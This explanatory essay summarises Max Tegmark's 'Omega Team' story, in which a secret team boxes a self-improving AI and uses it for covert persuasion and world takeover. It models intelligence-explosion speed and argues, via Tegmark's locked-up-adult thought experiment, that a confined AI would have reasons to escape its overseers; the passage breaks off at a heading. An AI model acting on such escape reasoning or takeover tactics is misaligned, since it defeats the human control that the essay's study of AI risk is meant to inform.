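# The Omega Team story: how a secret company project takes over the world with AI

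## What happens in the story, and where does it come from?

"The Tale of the Omega Team" is a short story about a small group inside a technology company that secretly builds a self-improving artificial intelligence (AI), grows rich from the AI's work and eventually governs the world. Max Tegmark (2017) wrote it as the prelude to his book *Life 3.0*, which is otherwise non-fiction. Tegmark is a professor of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded to reduce large-scale risks from advanced technology. He worked on cosmology and quantum information for about 25 years before turning to AI.

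Alfred A. Knopf brought the book out in the United States on 23 August 2017, and Allen Lane published it in Britain the same year. On 25 September the science magazine Nautilus ran the story by itself under a new title, *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). The Nautilus text matches the book's except for small cuts, such as the remark that nearly everyone on the team had once turned down a job at a hedge fund.

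The title *Life 3.0* comes from Tegmark's three stages of life, as recorded in sive.rs' notes on the book. Bacteria (Life 1.0) evolve both their hardware and their software. Humans (Life 2.0) evolve their bodies but learn, and so in a sense design, much of their software. Life 3.0 would design both. The AI in the story reaches this stage quickly. It finishes a redesign of itself an hour after launch, and within two years it runs on hardware it helped invent.

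### The ideas behind the plot

The team in the story acts on a real argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good, formerly chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking group, imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than any human could. The better machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

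People who quote the passage often drop that condition, as Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on the dangers of AI. They also tend to omit the paper's first sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a biographical note for an award in 1998, Good wrote that he now suspected "extinction" should replace "survival", because international competition would keep people from stopping a machine takeover. Tegmark quotes the 1965 passage in the story, including the condition.

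The idea is older than the paper. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, dates Good's first description of the intelligence explosion to 1959. It also records that in 1951 Turing expected machines to surpass human powers soon after they began to think, and at some stage to take control.

Tegmark defines his terms, and sive.rs reproduces the definitions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as humans. Superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in Good's argument, in which an AI designs a better AI, which then designs a better one still. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that quickly leads to superintelligence. Takeoff is the transition from below-human to far-above-human AI. It is fast if it takes days and slow if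 it takes years or decades.

The story's best-known forerunner on how an intelligence explosion could affect power is *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. *Superintelligence* quotes the same passage from Good and compares AI progress to a train that may not slow down at the station marked human-level. Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. It could then form a singleton, a world order with only one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making. Tegmark calls such a world a unipolar outcome, and he calls a world in which several actors keep some control a multipolar outcome. He argues that a fast takeoff makes a takeover easier, while a slow one makes many competing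 players more likely.

In Tegmark's story, a group of people forms the singleton and keeps the superintelligence locked in a server room, whereas in Bostrom's outline the superintelligence itself forms the singleton.

### The team, its motive and its two rules

The rest of the company earns its money from narrow AI, programs that each do a limited job. The Omega Team, or the Omegas, works on the CEO's dream of general intelligence. Colleagues regard the Omegas as likeable dreamers who will always be decades from their goal, and put up with them for the prestige and the occasional improved algorithm. The Omegas have cultivated that image because they are very close to achieving general intelligence.

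The CEO has picked each member of the Omega Team for research talent, ambition and a strong wish to help humanity. They know the plan is dangerous, but they go ahead because they are convinced that if they don't do it first, someone less idealistic will. Tegmark compares them to the many leading physicists who joined the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb for much the same reason.

Their AI, Prometheus, is at first far worse than people in many areas, including social skills, because the Omegas have pushed it to excel at one task, programming AI systems. This narrows Good's argument, in which the machine surpasses humans at everything before the explosion starts. The Omegas need only this one skill, because Prometheus can use it to improve itself. They expect that repeated improvement will make it smart enough to teach itself every other useful human skill.

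Two rules govern the project from then on.

The Omega Team keeps its project secret from the world. The CEO warns the team that if powerful governments found out, they would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to shut the project down or, preferably, steal its code.

The other is confinement of the AI, also called boxing, which means keeping it cut off from the internet and limiting what goes in and out. The Omegas cannot tell how Prometheus's goals will change as it redesigns itself, so they rely on confinement and do not count on what is now called alignment, making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Prometheus runs on a custom-built cluster in an access-controlled room with no internet connection. It learns from a local copy of much of the web, including Wikipedia, the Library of Congress, Twitter and a selection from YouTube. Only messages and documents come out, and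 they go to one computer that the Omegas control.

To contain the programs that Prometheus writes for use elsewhere, the team builds a virtual machine, a program that simulates a computer, and nicknames it Pandora's Box. It has no keyboard, screen, loudspeaker or network link. When the task is transcription, one audio file can go in and one text document can come out. After each file, the system wipes the whole memory and reinstalls the program so that the code cannot learn from one job to the next.

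### The timeline

Tegmark dates events to the hour on the first day and to the month for the first three months. He gives no dates after the second year.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Preceding months | The Omegas open thousands of online-work accounts in invented names and set up shell companies, firms that hide who really owns or controls a business |
| Friday, 9 a.m. | They launch Prometheus, which is slightly worse than they are at programming AI systems but vastly faster |
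| Friday, 10 a.m. | Prometheus completes version 2.0, slightly better and still below the human level |
| Friday, 2 p.m. | Version 5.0 launches and far exceeds the team's performance benchmarks |
| Friday, nightfall | Version 10.0 starts earning money from paid online tasks |
| Sunday night | The team watches the first film that Prometheus has made |
| The next Friday | The media site opens with three series of three episodes each |
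| Within a month of opening | Revenue reaches $10 million a day |
| After two months | The site overtakes Netflix |
| After three months | Revenue exceeds $100 million a day |
| Within a year of the first launch | Free news channels start all over the world |
| Within two years | Hired engineers produce much better computer hardware than the world has known |
| After about two years | The news channels move from winning trust to persuasion |
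| Later, undated | Parties that back the Omegas' programme win landslides, and an alliance of Omega companies becomes a world government |

### Making money

The first income comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace where people do small paid jobs online, such as transcribing recordings or classifying images. If the work is done well, customers can't tell whether a program did it. Prometheus can do about half of the task categories acceptably well. For each of these, it writes a small program that does only that task, and the Omegas run copies on computers they rent from Amazon's cloud service. Every dollar of rent brings in more than two dollars. Customers typically pay after about eight hours, and the team spends the income on more computing, so its money doubles every eight hours, which Tegmark gives as a return of 9 percent an hour.

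Earnings stop growing at about $1 million a day, because the supply of tasks is running short and earning more would attract attention. This income is already enough that the Omegas no longer have to ask the company's finance chief for cash.

The team debates what to do next. They consider the stock market but reject it, partly because new rules on derivatives limit what they can do there and partly because their own products would earn far more. Prometheus could also hack its way to inside information, but they decide the gains aren't worth the risk of being noticed.

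Computer games look much better to the team. *The Elder Scrolls V: Skyrim* grossed over $400 million in its first week in 2011, and the team believes Prometheus could make something as addictive in 24 hours with $1 million of cloud computing. If such a game took in $250 million in a week, the investment would double eight times in eight days, a return of 3 percent an hour. If Prometheus also made a suite of other games every day, the team could earn $10 billion before long.

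A cybersecurity specialist on the team talks them out of selling games. A game needs full access to the player's machine, so Pandora's Box cannot contain it. The Omegas cannot fully understand what a complicated program written by Prometheus would do on a computer with an internet connection, and the program might start spreading itself. A curious player might also take the code apart and find the box. For the same reasons, they give up the rest of the software market, worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

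Because the AI is confined, the Omegas are limited to products that are valuable, purely digital and easy for people to inspect, such as text and film. To keep the project secret, they start with animation, since realistic films would raise questions about who the actors are.

Prometheus is bad at films at first because it lacks practice. By Sunday morning it can watch a two-hour film, read the reviews and read any book the film is based on, all in about a minute. After a few hundred films it predicts fairly well what reviewers and different audiences will think. Its own first film is a fantasy-comedy in the style of Disney's *Frozen*, and computing the images uses up most of that day's $1 million. The Omegas watch it with beer and popcorn. They laugh at the jokes, and a few tear up at the end.

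The first episode of each series on the site is free, and the others cost 49 cents. Dozens of new series follow in the first month, for viewers from toddlers to adults. They come out in all the major languages, with mouth movements and gestures to match each one. Prometheus could already make films with simulated actors that viewers couldn't tell from real ones, but the Omegas hold this back to avoid revealing what Prometheus can do. People do the jobs that the Omegas don't trust Prometheus with, such as buying advertisements and recruiting staff.

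As a cover story, the company claims to buy its material from young studios in poor regions, in places like Tiruchchirappalli in India and Yakutsk in Russia, where few journalists will go to check. When outsiders start to speculate that the company has strong AI (another name for AGI), the Omegas spend a small part of their revenue on disinformation. They also hire real screenwriters around the world, none of whom knows about Prometheus.

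### Technology and jobs

Relying on Amazon's cloud at this scale would attract suspicion, so the Omegas have engineers build data centres around the world under the names of seemingly unrelated shell companies. Prometheus designs the centres using only parts that anyone can buy. The people who run the centres think they manage an ordinary commercial cloud.

Prometheus also sees how to improve the chips themselves. The quick way to build them would be a factory of robots under its direct control, but the Omegas refuse because they fear Prometheus would break out. Instead, they hire large numbers of scientists and engineers at several sites and give them research reports by Prometheus, pretending that colleagues at the other sites wrote them. Because Prometheus has already worked out the next steps, the work avoids the usual years of trial and error and goes as fast as people can understand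 and build what the reports describe. The Omegas keep the resulting hardware secret and use it only to upgrade Prometheus.

The public sees a technology boom. A South Korean startup sells a battery that stores twice the energy of a laptop battery at half the mass, and a German company announces a mass-producible wire that superconducts at room temperature. A cancer drug that works against the most common mutations enters trials. Robots gradually replace most workers in many industries, including manufacturing, transport, construction and farming. The Omegas own all these firms through chains of intermediaries that a team of lawyers has set up.

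The firms spend much of their profit on community projects, such as schools, care for the elderly or housing, and often hire people whose jobs the new technology has destroyed. Prometheus works out which jobs would benefit the workers and the community most for the least cost. In a 1962 book chapter that Barrat quotes, Good expected intelligent machines to offer useful political and economic suggestions. He thought they would need to, partly because the robots they designed would put people out of work. The projects in Tegmark's story also have political uses, and local politicians receive generous donations and get credit for encouraging the work.

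### News, elections and the Alliance

The Omegas planned to take over the world from the beginning, and their media company is meant to help them do that as well as make money. Its news channels are free, carry no advertisements and lose money by design. They hire excellent journalists at high salaries. They also pay members of the public for tips, though many of the scoops they credit to citizens come from Prometheus, which monitors the internet in real time. In politically divided countries, the Omegas run a separate channel for each side, apparently under different owners. In countries with censorship, they comply with the government and wait. Prometheus advises them which politicians to flatter, which to expose and whom to bribe. Rival networks cannot compete with a richer organisation that gives its product away, and many sell up, usually to a consortium that later turns out to belong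 to the Omegas.

Once the channels are the most trusted in the world, the Omega team starts using them to persuade people. The coverage pushes viewers towards the political centre and plays down old hostilities, with touching stories about traditional enemies and investigations into people who profit from conflict. Films and documentaries dramatise nuclear war. The team also persuades people through online courses on almost any subject, fitted to each student's knowledge and background. Some of these are what Tegmark calls "persuasion sequences", series of videos in which each video shifts the viewer's opinion a little and makes them want to watch the next.

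This builds support for a programme of seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts in government social services, cuts in military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Their hidden purpose is to wear down every existing centre of power. The policies from tax cuts to open borders weaken states. Because the Omegas own the media, democracy gives them more say in who leads. Socially responsible companies take over services that governments used to provide.

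Many powerful people resist, to little effect. The right finds that the Omegas have taken most of its slogans, and that the tax cuts mainly help its high-tech competitors. The left dislikes free trade and the loss of public services but likes the military cuts and the fall in poverty. Traditional industries fight one another over limited bailout money. Most voters tell pollsters that their lives are improving. Tegmark explains that before Prometheus the poorer half of humanity earned only about 4 percent of the world's income, so the Omegas can win these people over with a modest fraction of their profits.

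Candidates whom Prometheus has selected and groomed win elections by a landslide in country after country. A group of Omega companies then founds the Humanitarian Alliance, officially to coordinate the community projects. The Alliance gives people work towards its cause and not just cash, and the growing movement for a universal basic income collapses. Many people come to feel more loyal to the Alliance than to their own governments. As national budgets shrink, its budget outgrows those of all governments combined, and it gradually takes on the role of a world government. A few dictators and others who refuse its money hold out by force, until well-planned coups or mass uprisings remove them.

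The story ends with a single power running the planet for the first time, and with a question about the Omegas: "what specifically was their plan?" Tegmark then asks readers whether anything remotely like this could happen, and whether they would want it to.

Tegmark returns to the story in chapter 4 of *Life 3.0*, where he breaks an AI-powered takeover into three steps: build human-level AGI, use it to create superintelligence, then use or unleash the superintelligence to take over the world. He places the Omega story at the fastest and most dramatic end of the range of takeover scenarios. He writes that such scenarios deserve detailed study even if they are not the most likely, because people need to understand them well enough to take precautions unless they can convince themselves that these outcomes are extremely unlikely. He then describes darker versions of the plot, in which the CEO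 builds a police state, armed agents raid the company and seize its technology, or Prometheus breaks free of the Omegas. Tegmark writes that he doesn't know what the Omegas themselves want once they control the world.

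## Could an AI improve itself that fast, and leave every rival behind?

The rest of the story depends on its first Friday, when Prometheus goes through nine redesigns in roughly eleven hours. No other team comes close, on that day or afterwards. Competitors usually copy a new technology within months or years, so an AI would have to improve much faster than that to stay ahead of them.

### A model of the loop

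Economists describe research with a simple equation, which people who study AI progress have borrowed:

g = k·E^λ·A^(−β)

A is the quality of AI software, meaning how much it achieves with a given amount of computing power. Doubling A halves the computing power needed for the same result. The growth rate of A is g, research effort is E, and k is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the return to extra effort and is usually below 1, because people who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this equation to technology as a whole, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies it to AI.

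While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research those computers can do. E then grows in proportion to A, and g becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, leading to an intelligence explosion. If λ is smaller, progress slows down even though AI does all the work. Good left β out of his argument because he didn't ask how much harder each new design would be than the last.

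This example is an illustration, not a forecast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, or doubles every 4.6 months. At that pace, nine doublings take three and a half years. If AI multiplied research effort by 1,000, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, growth would speed up by a factor of 1,000^0.6, or about 63, and the first doubling would take about two days. Because λ exceeds β, each doubling would be shorter than the last, and the ninth would take little more than a day. All nine would take about 15 days and make the software 512 times as efficient.

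A thousandfold boost in research effort fits the story. In the Nautilus text, Prometheus does thousands of person-years of work while the team drinks a Red Bull. Doing a thousand working years of research in one hour would take about two million people working at once, or 1,000 times a research staff of 2,000. But to fit nine doublings into eleven hours, Prometheus would need to multiply research effort by about 330,000.

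AI research also takes computing power, because researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. Suppose effort is the square root of the product of labour and a fixed stock of computing power. A thousandfold increase in labour now raises effort only about 32-fold and growth only about eightfold. Effort also grows only with the square root of A, so the loop slows down because half of λ (0.3) is less than β (still 0.5). The nine doublings take about ten months.

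The square root gives labour and computing equal weight. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a weight of 0.7 for cognitive labour, based on labour's share of spending on research and development. With that weight and everything else unchanged, the nine doublings take about three months.

| What research effort depends on | First doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
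| AI labour alone | 2.2 days | 1.2 days | 15 days |
| AI labour (weight 0.7) and fixed computing power (0.3) | 8 days | 12 days | 3 months |
| AI labour and fixed computing power, equal weights | 19 days | 58 days | 10 months |

With these values of λ and β, progress speeds up only if labour's weight is above about 0.83. In the top row, the formula reaches infinity after 32 days, so it must stop being realistic before then.

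Tegmark doesn't say how much each redesign improves Prometheus. Version 2.0 is only slightly better than the original, so nine doublings may be too many. But even if each redesign added just 10 percent, all nine would take more than two and a half days in the labour-only version of the example.

### Hanson's review

The model assumes that an AI can do the whole of AI research. The story also assumes that skill at programming AI systems soon turns into skill at everything else. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, attacked both assumptions in *Tegmark's Book of Foom* (2017), his review of the book. Hanson remarks that, despite its title, the book says little about redesigning hardware and is really about "foom", a nickname for a sudden burst of self-improvement by an AI.

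Hanson starts by noting that Prometheus learns half the task categories on Mechanical Turk within hours, without vast hardware or large records of how people did such tasks before, and makes world-class films within three days. He infers that Tegmark believes in a single, simple, general method, still undiscovered, that would let a computer become more intelligent in the abstract before it gets better at most particular tasks. The computer could then learn any skill with only modest data and hardware. The story also requires one small team to find this method and keep it secret, with nobody else close behind.

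Hanson objects that people don't learn this way. Students mostly pick up specific skills and struggle to apply a lesson even to a slightly different exam question a month later. Technology has mostly advanced gradually, and leading teams have usually been only modestly ahead. The nearest precedent he can think of is when humans first became able to talk, reason and copy one another. Those abilities didn't appear suddenly either, and humans then took roughly a million years to take over the planet.

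Tegmark had already given his answers in the book, and Hanson's review quotes them at length. Tegmark suspects that there are simpler ways to build a human-level mind than evolution's, since evolution had to produce brains that assemble, repair and reproduce themselves and use little energy. He compares the growth of machine ability to a rising sea. Once the water reaches AI design, machines improve machines and the rise no longer depends on people. A fast takeoff would leave other companies no time to catch up. He expects a single power to emerge eventually, because people have coordinated over ever larger distances throughout history and because a balance between several superintelligences seems unstable to him. He recommends humility to anyone who is sure that some of this won't happen.

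Hanson is "underwhelmed". He agrees that a team could stay ahead if it found a fast enough way to grow, but replies that this doesn't show much about how likely anyone is to find one. He thinks a slow trend towards wider coordination hardly implies that one AI will soon run the world. He also rejects Tegmark's case for doing safety work before anything goes wrong. Tegmark argues that people can no longer learn from mistakes once a single accident could outweigh all of a technology's benefits. Hanson sees no general trend towards technologies that dangerous, and says excessive precaution has arguably killed nuclear power.

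The review ends with several smaller complaints. Hanson doubts that a ban on autonomous weapons would work, because few military technologies are ever banned. He points out that the value of a basic income depends on the government's access to assets that are still valuable after AI takes the jobs. When Tegmark asks how people could be sure that AI "descendants" share their values, Hanson replies that he has no such guarantee from his own children.

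Tegmark's guess about generality has held up better than Hanson's. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how labs now first train a model on a huge body of text, then teach it skills such as solving science problems and writing code. This is fairly close to the general-first learning that Hanson found so unlikely. He was right, however, that it would take enormous amounts of data and hardware. It matters more for the story that the general method is no secret, because a method that several companies already use can't put one team alone in front.

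### Does computing power limit the loop?

In the example, the difference between 15 days and ten months comes entirely from computing power. Researchers have argued about the limit set by computing power since 2025, mostly using the term "software intelligence explosion", which means an intelligence explosion that needs no new hardware.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing. If so, the first AI systems that can fully automate AI development might create far more advanced ones within months on the same computers. The paper examines two obstacles. Labs can run only so many experiments at once, and each new generation of AI could take months to train. Training time alone would rule out the story's Friday timeline, in which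 version 2.0 is ready after an hour, unless Prometheus can rewrite itself without retraining.

Sceptics' main objection concerns the experiments. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, restated this objection using a formula that economists apply to labour and capital. Its parameter ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, both inputs are essential, and even unlimited labour can't raise the pace above a ceiling while computing power stays fixed.

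Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out where that ceiling would be. Epoch had used an estimate of ρ from US manufacturing, about −0.4, which would cap AI software progress at about six times its present speed. Other economic estimates put the cap between two and about 100 times the present speed. Nine doublings in eleven hours would be about 2,800 times the pace in the example, so all of these estimates rule the story out.

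The Forethought note gives many reasons to distrust estimates from other industries. The economic data typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The data also measure only the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a lab would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the number of experiments would grow even with fixed hardware.

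Algorithms have kept improving even though the world can run fewer experiments close to the size of the largest models than it could ten years ago. The note uses this to answer the objection that only such experiments count. It puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, which implies a ceiling of at least 32 times today's speed, so computing power would hold back only the later stages of an explosion. The author gives a 10–40 percent chance that software progress could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. That is about 17 doublings, or one every three weeks if they took the full year, whereas nine doublings in eleven hours is one every 73 minutes.

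Data from AI labs would be better evidence than data from factories, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected some for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the labs' use of computing power per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. The larger the response, the more easily the labs can substitute one for the other. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, and a value above 1 means that, by this measure, the two can replace each other easily.

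But larger models may need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity fell to about zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. A software-only explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as AI improved, which they consider implausible. With only 27 observations, the data are too limited to show which version is right. For lack of better figures, they also assumed that every lab used a third as much computing power for research as for training, every year.

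Tadepalli's paper, published in October 2026 by the research institute GovAI, adds another condition: an explosion requires fast enough progress in both efficiency (the amount of research an AI does per unit of computing) and capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). If efficiency rises quickly while some tasks still need people, those tasks limit the overall pace. If capability grows without efficiency, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more tasks, and each gets less computing power.

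Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and anything above 2 is enough to keep progress accelerating. Capability is well above its own threshold. But the estimates are so uncertain that both exceed their thresholds in only 49 percent of 200,000 simulations, and Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so it doesn't address Epoch's objection.

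The largest unknown is how fast efficiency is improving. Published estimates differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli's baseline is about 2.5-fold a year and mainly concerns the cost of running models. Using it instead of the sixfold figure in the example would roughly double every duration in the table. The example's ratio of λ to β, 1.2, is within the range of published central estimates that Tadepalli lists, from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

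### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Until recently, outsiders could only guess how far along the loop already was. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude, the company's model, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

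METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to find out how much difference this makes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the published figures. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

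If overall progress doubles, researchers' effective labour must have grown by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Part of the progress comes from more training compute, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, about four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates a boost of around ten times, close to the twelvefold boost that Anthropic staff report informally. In the equal-weights version of the example, ten times the labour also roughly doubles the pace.

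METR also measures models by the length of task they complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

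Real research is messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares projections from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. The projected length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Models seem to be particularly weak at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI research involves choosing what to work on, and if models stay weak at that, people will remain the bottleneck, as in Tadepalli's model, however well the models write code.

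Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes points that support both sides of the argument about computing power. He writes that recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from better algorithms, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders tend to assume. But he adds that computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research.

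METR's assessment led some forecasters to expect an explosion soon. The AI Futures Project, known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up of this size by November 2026, even in its most aggressive model. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's forecasters now expect AI that can replace the world's best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down, though some people at the labs now favour doing so. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist under which labs would stop at agreed limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

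Even these forecasters think in terms of months. In one of the simple models they use, superintelligence arrives in about a year if a software explosion happens. That is at the fast end of what Tegmark calls a slow takeoff. Matching the story's Friday would take a speed-up of about 2,800 times, while the best current estimate for a real company is about two times.

### How much a lead is worth

In the story, the Omegas have no competitors in sight, but in late 2026 several real labs are releasing frontier models within weeks of one another. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) describes a typical day, 24 October, when the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 55, ahead of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that each scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5, then about a month old, ranked higher. Moonshot also promised to let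 anyone download its model by 4 November.

Public scores can understate a lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the recent acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when the data include models the company hasn't released. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) A team in the Omegas' position could be further ahead than outsiders knew.

The value of such a lead depends on how fast the software improves. If it improves sixfold a year, a three-month lead amounts to a factor of 6^(1/4), or about 1.6, which a competitor could cancel by using 60 percent more computing power. If progress were twice as fast, the factor would be about 2.4. If the software doubled every ten days, three months would bring nine doublings, or a factor of 512, and no competitor could buy enough chips to compensate. With a doubling every two days, the formula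 gives 35 trillion, but in practice the leader would run into physical limits long before that, while the competitor had barely moved. At the pace of the story's first day, a 24-hour lead amounts to a factor of about 800,000.

A competitor that starts its own loop three months after the leader is far too late in the labour-only version of the example. In the equal-weights version, the leader is about 15 times ahead when the competitor starts, but the leader's doublings are already slowing down, and by the end of its ninth doubling it is only about three times ahead. Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a temporary lead could be "parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help build smarter AI, but in the model that happens only if the loop speeds up.

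It isn't clear that any lab is pulling ahead of the others yet. METR estimates from benchmarks that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier pace, compared with 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. The difference could reflect a growing lead. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two other explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

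Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers, so it evidently thinks rivals could use what it knows. Competitors might not have to wait for publication, because Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that outdoes human researchers, and perhaps the model itself.

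## Would the team stay in control of its AI?

A lead over every rival helps the Omegas only if Prometheus keeps working for them. By Friday evening Prometheus is better than they are at the skill they know best, and within months it is far better at almost everything else. They give it orders for years, and it never refuses one in the prelude.

Tegmark's characters don't assume that Prometheus is loyal. They rely on confinement, which is supposed to work whatever Prometheus wants.

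### What confinement costs

This caution costs the team a lot of revenue. The Omegas expect a single computer game to earn $250 million in its first week, so releasing one such game a day would bring in about $250 million a day within a week or so. The media company they set up instead takes three months to pass $100 million a day.

Refusing to build robot factories slows the team down further, because people first have to learn how to build new hardware. In the Nautilus text, better computers take up to two years, and the takeover takes even longer.

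The Omegas can wait without risking their lead because nobody is close behind them. A company with a competitor a few weeks behind would lose part of its lead with every such refusal and be tempted to relax its rules.

The delay also means confinement has to work for longer. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 1 percent chance of failing each month. Over five years, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45 percent. The monthly risk would probably also rise, because Prometheus would keep improving while its guards' abilities stayed the same.

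The rules for confining Prometheus also seem to loosen as the story goes on. In the first week, the Omegas won't run any complicated program written by Prometheus on a computer with an internet connection. Within a year or so, Prometheus finds news stories by monitoring the internet in real time. Later, Omega companies sell robots that replace most workers in several industries. Tegmark doesn't explain how live data reaches a disconnected machine, or who writes the robots' software. He no longer mentions confinement by the time the Alliance appears.

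### An adult locked up by five-year-olds

Tegmark is less confident than his characters that confinement would hold. In chapter 4 of the book, he writes that the best escape plans would be ones people can't imagine and so won't guard against. If a superintelligence did get out, he thinks people would probably have no idea how it had escaped. The Omegas may have blocked every route they can think of, but that is weak evidence that no others exist.

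He uses a thought experiment to explain why Prometheus would want to leave. The study guide publisher SuperSummary quotes its opening. In the scenario, a disease has killed everyone over the age of five except you, and a group of kindergartners has locked you in a cell and given you the task of helping humanity flourish. You could try to explain what to do, but you would probably find this frustratingly slow.

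The children's caution slows you down. They won't let you out to show them how to grow food, so you have to give instructions to children who can't read. They won't bring you tools they don't understand, in case you use them to get out. Tegmark bets that you would try to leave even if you fully shared the goal of helping the children, because you could help them much better from outside.

The Omegas are in the children's position. They have slowed Prometheus down enormously by insisting on staying in control, and every year of delay leaves problems unsolved and gives other people time to stop the plan. Their precautions therefore give Prometheus a reason to escape.

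Tegmark considers the reply that Prometheus would be loyal to the Omegas because they gave it its goal. He answers that human genes produced a desire for sex because it led to reproduction, yet people who understand this still use birth control, satisfying the desire without serving its purpose. Prometheus could likewise pursue its goal without caring what its makers had wanted from it.

Tegmark's argument works even if the adult is comfortable in the cell, because the children outside are still going hungry. This matters because an AI might not mind being locked up at all, whereas some of the story's force comes from how much people hate it. The argument depends much more on the prisoner's goal. An adult who wanted to help the children only in ways they agreed to would have a reason to stay and keep explaining. The Omegas would need Prometheus to have a goal like that and to keep it through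 every redesign.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped to found modern AI, made almost the same comparison in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes him as saying that human oversight of a much more intelligent system is like a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". Hinton added that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one.

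### Do most goals give an AI a reason to resist?

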